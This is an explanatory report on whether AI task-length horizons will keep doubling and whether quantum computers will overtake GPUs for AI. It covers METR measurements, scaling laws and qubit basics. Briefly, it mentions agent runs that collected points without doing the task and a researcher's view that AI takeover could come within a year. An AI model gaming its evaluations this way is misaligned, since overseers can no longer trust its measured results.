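# Will AI capability keep growing exponentially, and will quantum computers overtake today's AI hardware?

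## What the two questions ask, and the terms they need

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as chatbots and coding assistants run on conventional computer chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). Manufacturers first designed GPUs to draw images and later adapted them to AI arithmetic. AI systems have improved quickly, and many observers expect their capability to keep growing exponentially. Quantum computers hold information in single atoms, tiny superconducting circuits or other objects whose behaviour follows the rules of quantum physics. Laboratories have built small, error-prone quantum computers, and some people in the industry expect larger ones to overtake GPUs as the hardware for AI.

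People often make the two forecasts together because they think that if conventional chips reach a limit, quantum computers will take over and AI capability will keep growing exponentially. For decades, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, a pattern engineers call Moore's law, but that pattern has slowed. *How quantum technologies could open new frontiers for AI*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, connects the slowdown with AI models' growing demand for computing power and energy, and presents quantum technology as a possible way past the bottleneck.

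Still, either forecast could be right without the other. AI capability could keep doubling for years on ordinary chips, or it could stall for lack of money or data while quantum computers made steady progress in chemistry. Forecasts of AI growth can draw on years of measurements, while the case for a quantum takeover rests mostly on theory and company roadmaps.

### The wording of the questions

For the growth forecast, a version that could turn out false is:

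> Will the length of task that the best AI systems can complete keep doubling at a roughly constant interval until at least the end of 2030?

"Length of task" means the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the time a human expert needs for a task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Task length suits a question about exponential growth because it has no built-in ceiling and is measured in units of time, so doubling has a clear meaning. A test score cannot grow exponentially for long because it stops at 100%. Spending and computing power can, but they are inputs, which may grow while results stall.

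The end date matters too, because nothing physical grows exponentially forever and a forecast without a date can never be proved wrong. Under this wording, the answer is "no" if AI keeps improving but each doubling takes longer than the last.

For the quantum forecast:

> By the end of 2035, will a quantum computer train or run a frontier AI model faster or more cheaply than the best conventional AI hardware available at the time?

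USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), a reference guide for the US Congress, defines a frontier model as one of the most capable models available at a given time. The question includes "of the same date" because conventional chips will improve in the meantime.

The word "surpass" needs a careful definition because people use it loosely. Liang and Chen's *A coming quantum shock?* reports that Pat Gelsinger, Intel's former chief executive, forecast in late 2025 that quantum computing could become mainstream within two years. IBTimes UK's *AI Bubble 'Set to Pop'* paraphrases him as expecting quantum technology to surpass AI-optimised hardware. But PC Gamer's *Former CEO Pat Gelsinger reveals he was not given the opportunity* quotes him as saying that conventional, AI and quantum computing "will continue to coexist as a trinity", with quantum machines used for calculations the other two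 can't do.

These statements are compatible if "surpass" means doing something that no GPU can do. Researchers call this quantum advantage, which means that a quantum computer does a task with fewer resources than any known conventional method. A quantum computer that simulated a molecule better than any supercomputer would have achieved it, but data centres would still use GPUs for the same work as before. So an advantage on one special problem would not show that quantum computers had overtaken today's AI hardware. A quantum processor that took over one step of a training run would count only if it made the whole run faster or cheaper.

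### Exponential growth and the S-curve

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every period of equal length. Its doubling time therefore stays the same however large it becomes. Exponential growth can be slow, as with savings that earn 1% interest a year and take about 70 years to double.

A quantity that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2 to the power 12/*d* each year. Doubling every 3.6 months therefore means about tenfold growth a year, and doubling every 7 months means about 3.3-fold growth. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) found that time horizons have doubled roughly every 7 months since 2019. Both rates are exponential, but after three years the faster quantity has grown about 1,000-fold and the slower one about 35-fold. If both started at tasks that take a person one hour, the faster would reach tasks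 that take about half a year of work, and the slower would reach tasks that take about a week.

An S-curve looks exponential at first, then slows and levels off at a ceiling, as a colony of bacteria does when its food runs short. In the logistic curve, the standard mathematical form, the percentage growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling reached. The quantity grows at 90% of its original rate when it is at 10% of the ceiling, and at half its original rate when it is halfway there.

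This makes the early part of an S-curve very hard to tell from a true exponential. A logistic quantity takes only about 4% longer than an exponential to grow from 1% to 10% of its ceiling, and noisy data can easily hide that difference. METR adds that when analysts fit an S-curve to only its early part, small differences in the data can produce wildly different ceilings. A smooth exponential record is therefore weak evidence about where a ceiling lies, and any argument for or against one has to consider what drives the growth.

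### What AI hardware does

An AI model is a large set of numbers, called parameters, and a procedure for combining them with an input to produce an output. In a large language model, the kind behind ChatGPT, the input is text split into tokens (words or parts of words), and the output is a prediction of the next token.

Training is the search for good parameter values. The computer repeatedly runs examples through the model, scores the errors with a formula called the loss function, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the score. *A Primer on Quantum Machine Learning* (Chang and Cerezo, 2025) describes machine learning as starting from inputs and outputs and producing the rules that connect them, whereas ordinary programming starts from rules and inputs and produces outputs. Inference is the use of the trained model, with its parameters fixed. Developers pay for a training run once,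 but they pay for inference every time somebody sends a request. Because training and inference are different jobs, a new kind of machine might be better than GPUs at one and worse at the other.

Both jobs consist mainly of multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Each artificial neuron in a model multiplies its inputs by its own weights and adds up the results. Putting the weights of a layer's thousands of neurons into one matrix allows the whole layer to be computed as a single matrix multiplication. One multiplication or addition of decimal numbers is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Multiplying a matrix of *B* rows and *D* columns by one of *D* rows and *F* columns takes about 2*BDF* FLOP, because each of the *B* × *F* entries in the result needs *D* multiplications and nearly as many additions. Many writers confuse FLOP, which measures the amount of work, with FLOP per second,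 which measures speed, as Austin, Douglas, Frostig and colleagues note in *How to Scale Your Model* (2025), a textbook from Google DeepMind.

AI accelerators, such as GPUs and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), are chips that do huge numbers of these operations in parallel. Nvidia's H100, a widely used GPU, can perform about 989 trillion operations a second at the precision common in AI, according to *All About Rooflines*, the textbook's first chapter. But the chip also has to move numbers from its memory to the circuits that multiply them. The rate at which it can do this, called the memory bandwidth, is about 3.35 trillion bytes a second on the H100. The H100 therefore has to perform nearly 300 operations for every byte it fetches to keep all its arithmetic circuits busy. For the newer B200, imec's *What is your GPU* gives a similar figure of about 280.

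Large matrix multiplications can meet that demand. Doubling the side of two square matrices increases the arithmetic eightfold but the data only fourfold. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a later chapter of the same textbook, treats this unusual property as a large part of the reason developers build models out of matrix multiplications. Inference for a single user falls far short of the demand, because the chip has to fetch the parameters from memory for each token and performs only about one operation per byte. This uses roughly a third of 1% of an H100's arithmetic capacity. Batching solves much of the problem, because a chip that processes some 300 tokens at once uses each parameter it fetches for all of them.

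No single chip could train a frontier model in a useful time. The largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, Inside Privacy's summary of an expert assessment. One H100 running at its full rated speed would need about 3,200 years to do that much computation. Finishing in 100 days would take nearly 12,000 H100s at full speed, and more in practice, because the chips usually reach only 80 to 85% of their rated speed.

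Engineers can divide the work among chips in four main ways. They can give each group of chips a different share of the training data, split individual matrices across chips, assign different layers to different chips, or spread out "experts", which are sub-networks that each handle only some of the tokens. All four methods require the chips to exchange results, and once the exchange takes longer than the arithmetic, adding more chips helps little. A quantum computer would therefore have to beat a data centre full of linked accelerators and the software that keeps them in use.

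### Qubits, gates and interference

An ordinary computer stores information in bits, physical switches that are either 0 or 1. A quantum computer uses qubits. Measuring a qubit also gives 0 or 1, but until then the qubit can be in a superposition, a weighted combination of the two. Physicists call the weights amplitudes, and the square of an amplitude gives the probability of the matching result. In an example from ISO's *How quantum computers work*, a qubit has an amplitude of 0.6 for 0 and 0.8 for 1, so a measurement has a 36% chance of giving 0 and a 64% chance of giving 1.

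Unlike the probabilities for a biased coin, amplitudes can be negative (in general they are complex numbers), so they can cancel each other. Gates are operations that change a qubit's amplitudes. The quantum NOT gate swaps the two amplitudes. The Hadamard gate turns a definite 0 into an equal superposition, with both amplitudes about 0.71, and a definite 1 into a superposition with amplitudes of about 0.71 and −0.71.

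Applying the Hadamard gate once to a 0 and then measuring gives a random result. Applying it twice with no measurement in between gives 0 every time, whereas a fair coin is still random after a second toss. With two gates, two routes lead to the outcome 1, and their contributions of +0.5 and −0.5 cancel. Two routes also lead to the outcome 0, and their contributions of +0.5 each add up to 1. This cancelling and reinforcing is called interference, and quantum algorithms get their power from controlling it.

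Some gates act on two qubits, such as the controlled-NOT gate, which flips one qubit if the other is 1. If the controlling qubit is in an equal superposition and the other is 0, the gate leaves the pair in a combination of 00 and 11. Measuring either qubit then gives a random result, but the two results always match. Physicists call this entanglement. A full description of *n* entangled qubits takes 2ⁿ amplitudes, one for every string of 0s and 1s, so two qubits need four, three need eight, and 50 need about a quadrillion.

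### Why a quantum computer does not try every answer and pick the best

A quantum computer can run a calculation on a superposition of every possible input, so the popular account inspired by that doubling with each extra qubit is roughly right that the machine tests all possible answers at once. It is wrong that the machine then reads off the correct one. Measuring 50 qubits returns 50 bits, and the operator cannot choose which. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson explains in Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Quantum Computing So Hard to Explain?* that measuring an equal superposition of all answers just gives a random answer, which the operator could have picked without the machine. If one string out of a quadrillion is correct, the chance of seeing it is one in a quadrillion, and the measurement destroys the superposition.

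A useful algorithm needs a sequence of gates that makes contributions to wrong answers cancel and contributions to the right answer reinforce each other. The programmer has to find that sequence without knowing the right answer. Some problems have a mathematical structure that makes this possible. In 1994, the mathematician Peter Shor showed how to factor large numbers this way, by bringing out a repeating pattern from which the factors can be calculated. In NIST's *Quantum Logic Gates*, quantum computing researcher Stephen Jordan draws a comparison with a bank database that can provide the sum of all the balances, or the number of empty accounts, but never the full list.

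For the same reason, there is no general answer to how many times faster a quantum computer is. A quantum speedup means that the number of steps grows more slowly with the size of the problem than it does for a classical method. On small problems the quantum method may well be slower and more expensive, and it outperforms the classical one only beyond a certain size, if at all.

### Noise, physical qubits and logical qubits

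A stray electric field or a little heat can ruin a superposition, much as an accidental measurement would. Physicists call this loss decoherence, and they call the disturbances that cause it noise. NIST's *Quantum Computing Explained*, from March 2025, estimated that the best quantum computers of that time made roughly one error in every thousand operations, compared with about one in 10¹⁸ for an ordinary computer. If errors occur independently, a quantum calculation of 1,000 operations at that rate has a 37% chance of finishing without an error. For 10,000 operations, the chance is about one in 22,000.

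The known remedy is quantum error correction. Engineers spread the information of one qubit over the joint state of many, then repeatedly check for signs of errors without measuring the information itself. The individual devices are called physical qubits, and the reliable unit they form together is called a logical qubit. Aaronson estimated that each logical qubit would require dozens or even thousands of physical qubits. At that ratio, a machine with 1,000 physical qubits could hold a few dozen logical qubits at best, and possibly none.

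## The case that AI capability will keep growing exponentially

People who expect AI capability to keep growing exponentially argue mainly from past progress. The best AI systems have improved at a fairly steady rate since 2019, even as developers changed how they build them, and the simplest forecast is that this will continue for the next few years. The writer Ethan Mollick gives a popular version of the argument in One Useful Thing's *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)*. He counts twenty models that have held the lead since OpenAI's GPT-4, which led from early 2023 to early 2024. Between GPT-4's release and the spring of 2026, the length of task that the leading model could complete doubled eight times, from about four minutes to about 17 hours, or about once every four and a half months.

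AI capability kept growing, and if anything grew faster, after developers changed how they improved their models, which suggests that the growth does not depend on one technique. Until 2024, progress came largely from training bigger models on more text. Developers then turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. They train these models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. In October 2025, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the year's improvements had come largely without larger training runs.

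On this view, a forecaster doesn't need to know what the next technique will be. The usual precedent is Moore's law. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* recounts that Intel cofounder Gordon Moore saw the number of components on a chip doubling roughly every year and predicted that this would continue, and that the pattern held for more than 50 years. Moore could not have known how factories would make chips decades later. But the doubling time lengthened from about one year to about two, so the precedent supports long-lasting growth better than a constant doubling time.

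### How METR measures a time horizon

Most of the record comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. Its researchers wanted a lasting measure because ordinary benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) saturate, meaning that models soon score close to 100%. Scores on the harder test that follows can't be compared with scores on the old one, and Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that this makes it impossible to draw a long trend line. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., March 2025) proposed the time horizon, which places every task on one scale, the time a human needs to complete it.

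"Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks" combines three sets of tasks. The easiest consists of 66 single steps that take a software developer 1 to 30 seconds. The hardest, RE-Bench, contains research problems on which most experts make some progress in eight hours. HCAST covers much of the range between them. Nearly all the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can check whether an attempt succeeded.

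METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average and times them on most of the tasks. It takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which gives one very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours. These people have no prior knowledge of the project, so METR compares a two-hour task with what a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project would probably be faster.

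Next, an AI agent, a model with software that lets it use tools, attempts each task six times. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent got the points without doing the work. The longer a task takes people, the less often agents succeed at it. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper, offers a reason: agents seem to struggle more with stringing many actions together than with any single step.

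METR then fits a logistic curve to each model's successes and failures, using the logarithm of the human time. The curve has the form

*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵏ)

where *P* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs, and *k* sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. METR picks the values of *h* and *k* that best match the results. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is exactly 50%, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. Suppose that *h* is four hours and *k* is 1. The model then has a one-in-three chance at an eight-hour task and an 80% chance at a one-hour task, which makes one hour its 80% time horizon.

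This curve describes one model at one moment, and it flattens at the ends because a probability can't go below 0% or above 100%. The same mathematical form describes S-shaped growth, but the flattening here has no bearing on whether AI progress will flatten out.

Finally, METR plots each model's horizon against its release date on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling takes up the same height. It draws a straight line through the frontier models, those with the longest horizon at the time of their release, and the slope gives the doubling time. For models released up to March 2025, METR also tried a linear trend and a hyperbolic one, which grows faster than any exponential and reaches infinity at a fixed date. The exponential fitted much better than either.

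A two-hour horizon refers to the time people need for a task, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they manage. An agent's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

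### Three doubling times from one set of data

The 2025 paper covered 170 tasks and 13 models. GPT-2, from 2019, completed no task that took a person more than a minute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released by Anthropic in early 2025, completed half of the tasks that took a person about 59 minutes, as Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025) reported. METR extended the seven-month doubling trend and projected that models would reach tasks that take a person a month, or 167 working hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. Second Thoughts took this pace as evidence against the most aggressive forecasts of the time, which required faster progress.

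In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, a revision with 228 tasks. It increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31 and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. The doubling time from 2019 onwards hardly changed, at 196 days, though this figure still relies on the old estimates for the three earliest models. Fitting the trend from a later start date gives a much shorter doubling time.

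| Models included | Doubling time | Growth per year | Month-long tasks | Horizon at the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | early 2028 | about 3 years of work |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold | mid-2027 | about 80 years of work |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | early 2027 | about 7,000 years of work |

The doubling times are METR's. The last two columns extend each one from the 12 hours that METR measured for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, counting 2,000 working hours to a year. The projected dates for AI reaching month-long tasks differ by only about a year across the three rates, but the projected task lengths for the end of 2030 differ by a factor of about 2,000. The bottom right figure also shows why distant values shouldn't be read literally. METR counts only coherent pieces of work that people couldn't split up and do in parallel,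 and it is hard to say what task of that kind would take one person 7,000 years.

Forecasters have a good reason to prefer the recent trend lines, which leave out models built by older methods. But these lines rest on fewer models, and their slope changes when the tasks change. On the new suite, METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, although the models were the same. Such revisions cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. It also timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

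*METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that time horizons are growing about tenfold a year, doubling every 3.6 months, compared with roughly threefold a year before 2024. The tenfold rate is between METR's two faster estimates.

In 2025, the existing trend predicted AI progress better than a plausible argument for a sudden jump. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt saw fairly strong arguments for a jump because companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning, which could have meant a horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of a little over two hours. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) concluded that progress that year had been somewhat but not much faster than its historical rate, with a doubling time of about 135 days.

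Ajeya Cotra instead predicted too little progress. In January 2026 she started from the long-run trend, added a little for the possibility of a faster one, and guessed that the best horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. She gave an 80% chance that it would stay below about 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached roughly 12 hours within weeks, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) judged that her forecast already looked much too conservative. If the horizon doubled every four months from that point, it would exceed 70 hours by the end of December. Her error is evidence against the seven-month doubling trend, not against exponential growth.

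### When the tasks ran out, and the longer ones that followed

The 12-hour figure was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks it completes to make a good estimate, and Claude Opus 4.6 could do some of the hardest tasks in the suite. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes David Rein of METR: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real or a statistical accident.

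In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The chart was the most influential evidence for exponential growth, but it had reached the upper limit of what it could reliably measure, and for the next six months it could not show whether the growth was continuing.

METR addressed this on 20 November 2026 with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which extended the measurements to far longer and more open-ended tasks than those in the earlier suites. The main result is that capability is still improving exponentially on tasks whose success a program can check, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology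 Review. Models did worse on tasks that required judgment. The update therefore removes one possible objection to the extrapolation, that growth might have stalled unnoticed once the old tasks became too easy.

The rate is still uncertain, and the update's full title includes the warning that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR estimated how long its new tasks would take people, and errors in those estimates distort the measured horizon. If experts guess 80 hours for a task that would really take 40, a model that can just manage it appears one doubling further ahead than it is, which at recent rates is about four months of progress. If every estimate were off by the same proportion, the whole trend line would shift but its slope wouldn't change. But if experts overestimate the longest tasks by more than the shorter ones, the newest models' horizons will be overstated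 the most, and the calculated doubling time will be too short.

### Other measures that have risen at a similar pace

A trend in one organisation's tests could result from its choice of tasks. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has run a separate series on cybersecurity, with its own tasks and a stricter 80% success rate. In November 2025, it estimated that the time horizon in this series was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) compares this with a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's software tasks over about the same period. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did much better than AISI's 4.7-month trend predicted. AISI said it couldn't yet tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start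 of a faster trend.

The agreement between the two series supports the case for continued exponential growth, though less strongly than agreement between two fully independent measurements would. Both series consist of technical tasks with checkable answers, and AI companies have trained their models heavily on such tasks.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), produced by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks into a single score for each model, so that models that took different tests can be compared. Epoch estimates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. On OpenAI's internal version of the index, the gain since August 2025 is 16.4 points a year, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The two figures cover different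 periods and come from different versions of the index, so the difference between them is weak evidence that progress is accelerating.

A steady gain in ECI points is linear, not exponential, and a point has no natural meaning, unlike an hour. The index supports the exponential forecast only through its link to a quantity that doubles, such as the time horizon. If the time horizon doubles every four months while the ECI rises by 14 points a year, each doubling corresponds to a little under 5 points, so steady progress on the index is consistent with exponential growth in task length. Some forecasters use this link to estimate horizons for models that METR hasn't tested, but those estimates are reliable only if the number of points per doubling stays fixed.

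It is unclear whether progress has sped up in general or only in the areas that METR and AISI test. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three metrics, all of which lean heavily towards programming and mathematics. It did not find the same speed-up on WeirdML V2, a test that models take without outside tools, but about one year of earlier data is too little to rule one out. Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

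Benchmarks that score models out of 100% show the same trend more roughly. During 2025, the leading score on Humanity's Last Exam, which has very difficult questions from experts in over 100 fields, rose from about 5% to about 25% by October. On FrontierMath, whose problems take mathematicians hours or days, it rose from about 10% to about 25%. Scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of doctoral-level science, were already near the ceiling, and leading models went from about 75% in December 2024 to 85%. Mollick adds that the cost of a correct answer on GPQA has fallen 750-fold, from 30 cents to 0.04 cents.

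Supporters of the forecast also point to how quickly new tests stop being useful, even when they are designed to last. METR published its first suite in March 2025 and doubled the number of long tasks in January 2026. By May, 14 months after the first release, one model had exceeded the range METR could measure. That same month, AISI reported success rates near 100% on the longest tasks in its cybersecurity suite.

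OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports how often the company's agents complete tasks that its own researchers give them. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's kind of curve to these four numbers puts the 50% horizon at a little under one hour in March and a little over two in October, or one doubling about every five months. The estimate is crude because it uses only two points for each month, and OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over as the agents improved. Still, it suggests exponential growth on real work too, though from a much lower level than on METR's tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a critique based largely on OpenAI's data, the technologist Ramez Naam argues that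 this gap is widening.

### The fastest forecasts

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, has called METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", as quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. The group became known in 2025 for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems surpass human ability across a wide range of mental work by 2027. The scenario relies on a feedback loop in which coding agents speed up AI research, which produces better models that become better coding agents. Each doubling then takes less time than the one before, so growth is faster than exponential rather than a simple extension of METR's line.

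In February 2026, the group judged that progress had run at about two-thirds of the pace in its scenario and pushed the likely arrival of AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most mental work) back to between 2029 and 2032, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026). In November, it moved its forecast earlier.

The November change followed METR's review of internal data at Anthropic. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the review found that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz considers it quite possible that an AI able to automate AI research completely will arrive in 2027, but he puts the chance somewhat below 50% and presents this as a disagreement with the AI Futures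 Project. Mowshowitz reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, said in the same weeks that he sees a potential takeover by AI systems within 6 to 12 months and wants developers to pause.

These forecasts moved by several years within nine months, which shows how sensitive they are to the latest data. Mowshowitz asks whether people who changed their minds in November really depended so heavily on a few points on a graph. The forecasts are this sensitive partly because, in a model where growth speeds up further growth, a slightly stronger feedback loop brings the steep part of the curve forward by years. Two forecasters can therefore agree on nearly everything that has happened so far and still give very different dates.

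Forecasts from the companies tend to be shorter-term and concern particular kinds of work. In January 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at Davos that the industry was 6 to 12 months away from AI handling most software engineering from start to finish. Boris Cherny, who heads Anthropic's coding product, said that AI already wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. Amodei's window ends in January 2027, and OpenAI's measurements do not suggest that the industry is about to get there. In October, OpenAI's agents succeeded without help on only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for the systems that run its models. Writing code under human direction is easier than doing the engineering alone, so AI could write nearly all of Anthropic's code without being close to handling the engineering by itself.

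OpenAI also measures progress towards automated research, and it wants governments to require AI companies to report such figures. It adds that its reports don't mean it intends to pursue full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors. Researchers still played a central part in the work that its current figures cover, and anyone forecasting full automation has to assume that AI will take over the parts that agents now do badly.

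### What the extrapolation takes for granted

A forecast that extends the doubling trend to the end of 2030 could become impossible to check before then, even if AI keeps improving. Even on the slowest of METR's three estimates, the best systems would by that time complete tasks that take a person about three years. A good estimate needs dozens of test tasks, and nobody is likely to pay several professionals to spend three years each on a single task. METR would have to rely on guesses about how long people would take, or switch to another measure.

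Extrapolating the trend also assumes that whatever has driven the growth will keep increasing. Companies have used much more computing power for each generation of models and have found better training methods. The trend line doesn't show whether they can afford to continue. Growth has continued past earlier limits, which is some evidence that it will do so again, but the record covers less than eight years. Extending it to the end of 2030 means projecting forward by more than half its length.

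The faster trend since 2024 may not last, because much of its speed may come from a one-time increase in spending on reinforcement learning. When companies first applied reinforcement learning to reasoning models, it was a small part of their training spending, so they could increase it many times over without raising their total budgets much. Once it makes up a sizable fraction of the total, it can grow only as fast as the total does. *METR time horizons now 10x year* therefore predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. METR's November result, that growth on checkable tasks is still exponential, doesn't show whether the faster pace will continue, since a return to a seven-month doubling would also be exponential.

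Most people who use the METR chart to predict the effects of AI also assume that task length represents general capability. The task-length forecast could come true even if that assumption is wrong, because models could keep doubling their horizon on programming problems while remaining poor at work with no clear measure of success. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own staff. None of them, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

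The trend comes from years in which companies competed to advance as fast as they could. Amodei has since called for a slower pace, and Mowshowitz expects his dates to move later if companies or governments agree to limit development. Without such an agreement, the extrapolation looks more secure for the next year than for the three after it. During its work at Anthropic, METR found no sign of a major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months, but said it was not confident in that conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the judgment.

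## The case that AI progress will slow

People who expect AI progress to slow mostly accept the record of recent years, but they doubt that the spending behind it can keep growing as fast. Companies kept capability growing by multiplying the computing power (compute) they used, and no company can multiply its spending forever. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) estimates that US spending on AI compute grew by more than 140% a year in both 2024 and 2025, and that raw computing capacity grew by more than 200% a year. Five more years of 140% growth would multiply spending about 80-fold. If progress in capability depends on growth in compute, it will slow when that growth slows, even if nobody reaches a hard limit.

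A panel of 12 experts made a version of this argument in November 2026, in the latest five-yearly report of Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on AI. According to *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026), the panel credits the main advances of the past five years to scaling, building AI with ever more compute and data. It finds that good new training data is getting scarce and that frontier models need more computing power than developers can reasonably pay for. The panel expects further gains to come from better algorithms, smaller models and letting models reason for longer, so whether progress slows depends on how well these methods work.

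### Diminishing returns in the scaling laws

In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's loss, its error in predicting the next token, follows a power law. The lecture notes *Scaling Laws* give the formula as

*L*(*x*) = (*x*₀ / *x*)^α

where *x* is the number of parameters, the amount of training data or the compute, and *x*₀ and α are constants that researchers fit to experiments. Under a power law, multiplying the input by a given factor always divides the error by the same factor, however large the input already is. These laws persuaded many people to invest in scale. Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei have both said that the discovery led them to build much larger systems, according to Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025).

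Under the same laws, large improvements require enormous increases in compute. Kaplan's exponent for compute was about 0.05. If the reducible error, the part that a better model could remove, falls as compute to the power −0.05, then halving it takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much compute. Halving it again takes another factor of a million. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who has written a series of essays on the subject, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that the law does hold over many orders of magnitude, but that it is "a pretty bad scaling relationship".

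*Scaling Laws* estimates that training xAI's Grok 3 took about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A training run a million times larger would need about 19 billion H100s running at their full rated speed for a year.

The example is a weak forecast for two reasons. First, the exponent is an early estimate, and the result is very sensitive to it. With an exponent of 0.15, halving the error would take about 100 times more compute. Second, the error is a poor guide to what a model can do. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more compute for pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. With Kaplan's exponent, such a step cuts the error by only about 21%, yet each new model could do far more than the one before. So although the scaling laws show that steady gains require compute to keep multiplying, they don't show on their own that the time horizon will grow more slowly.

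### What happens if compute grows more slowly

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, work out the consequences for METR's measure. They start from the idea that the time horizon depends on effective compute, the amount used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. This gives

growth of horizon = *s* × (growth of training compute + growth of algorithmic efficiency)

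where *s* is the percentage by which the horizon grows when effective compute grows by 1%. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which also take compute. In the model, algorithmic efficiency therefore grows in proportion to the growth of experimental compute. If companies expand training and experiments at the same pace, both terms in the brackets rise and fall together, and the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute. Halving the growth rate of compute would turn a seven-month doubling time into one of 14 months. The horizon would still grow exponentially, but more slowly than before.

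The model requires *s* to stay constant. To test this, Whitfill and his coauthors compared language models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose developers used the same algorithms within each family. On logarithmic scales, a single slope explained about 91% of the variation in time horizon within families, and 95% after they corrected for models whose size and training data were out of balance. The gains levelled off somewhat among the largest models, and the researchers don't treat the result as decisive.

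Whitfill and colleagues then applied the model to OpenAI's spending projections, as reported in 2025, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. In the resulting forecast, AI systems reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. The delay for an 80% success rate is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after compute growth slows.

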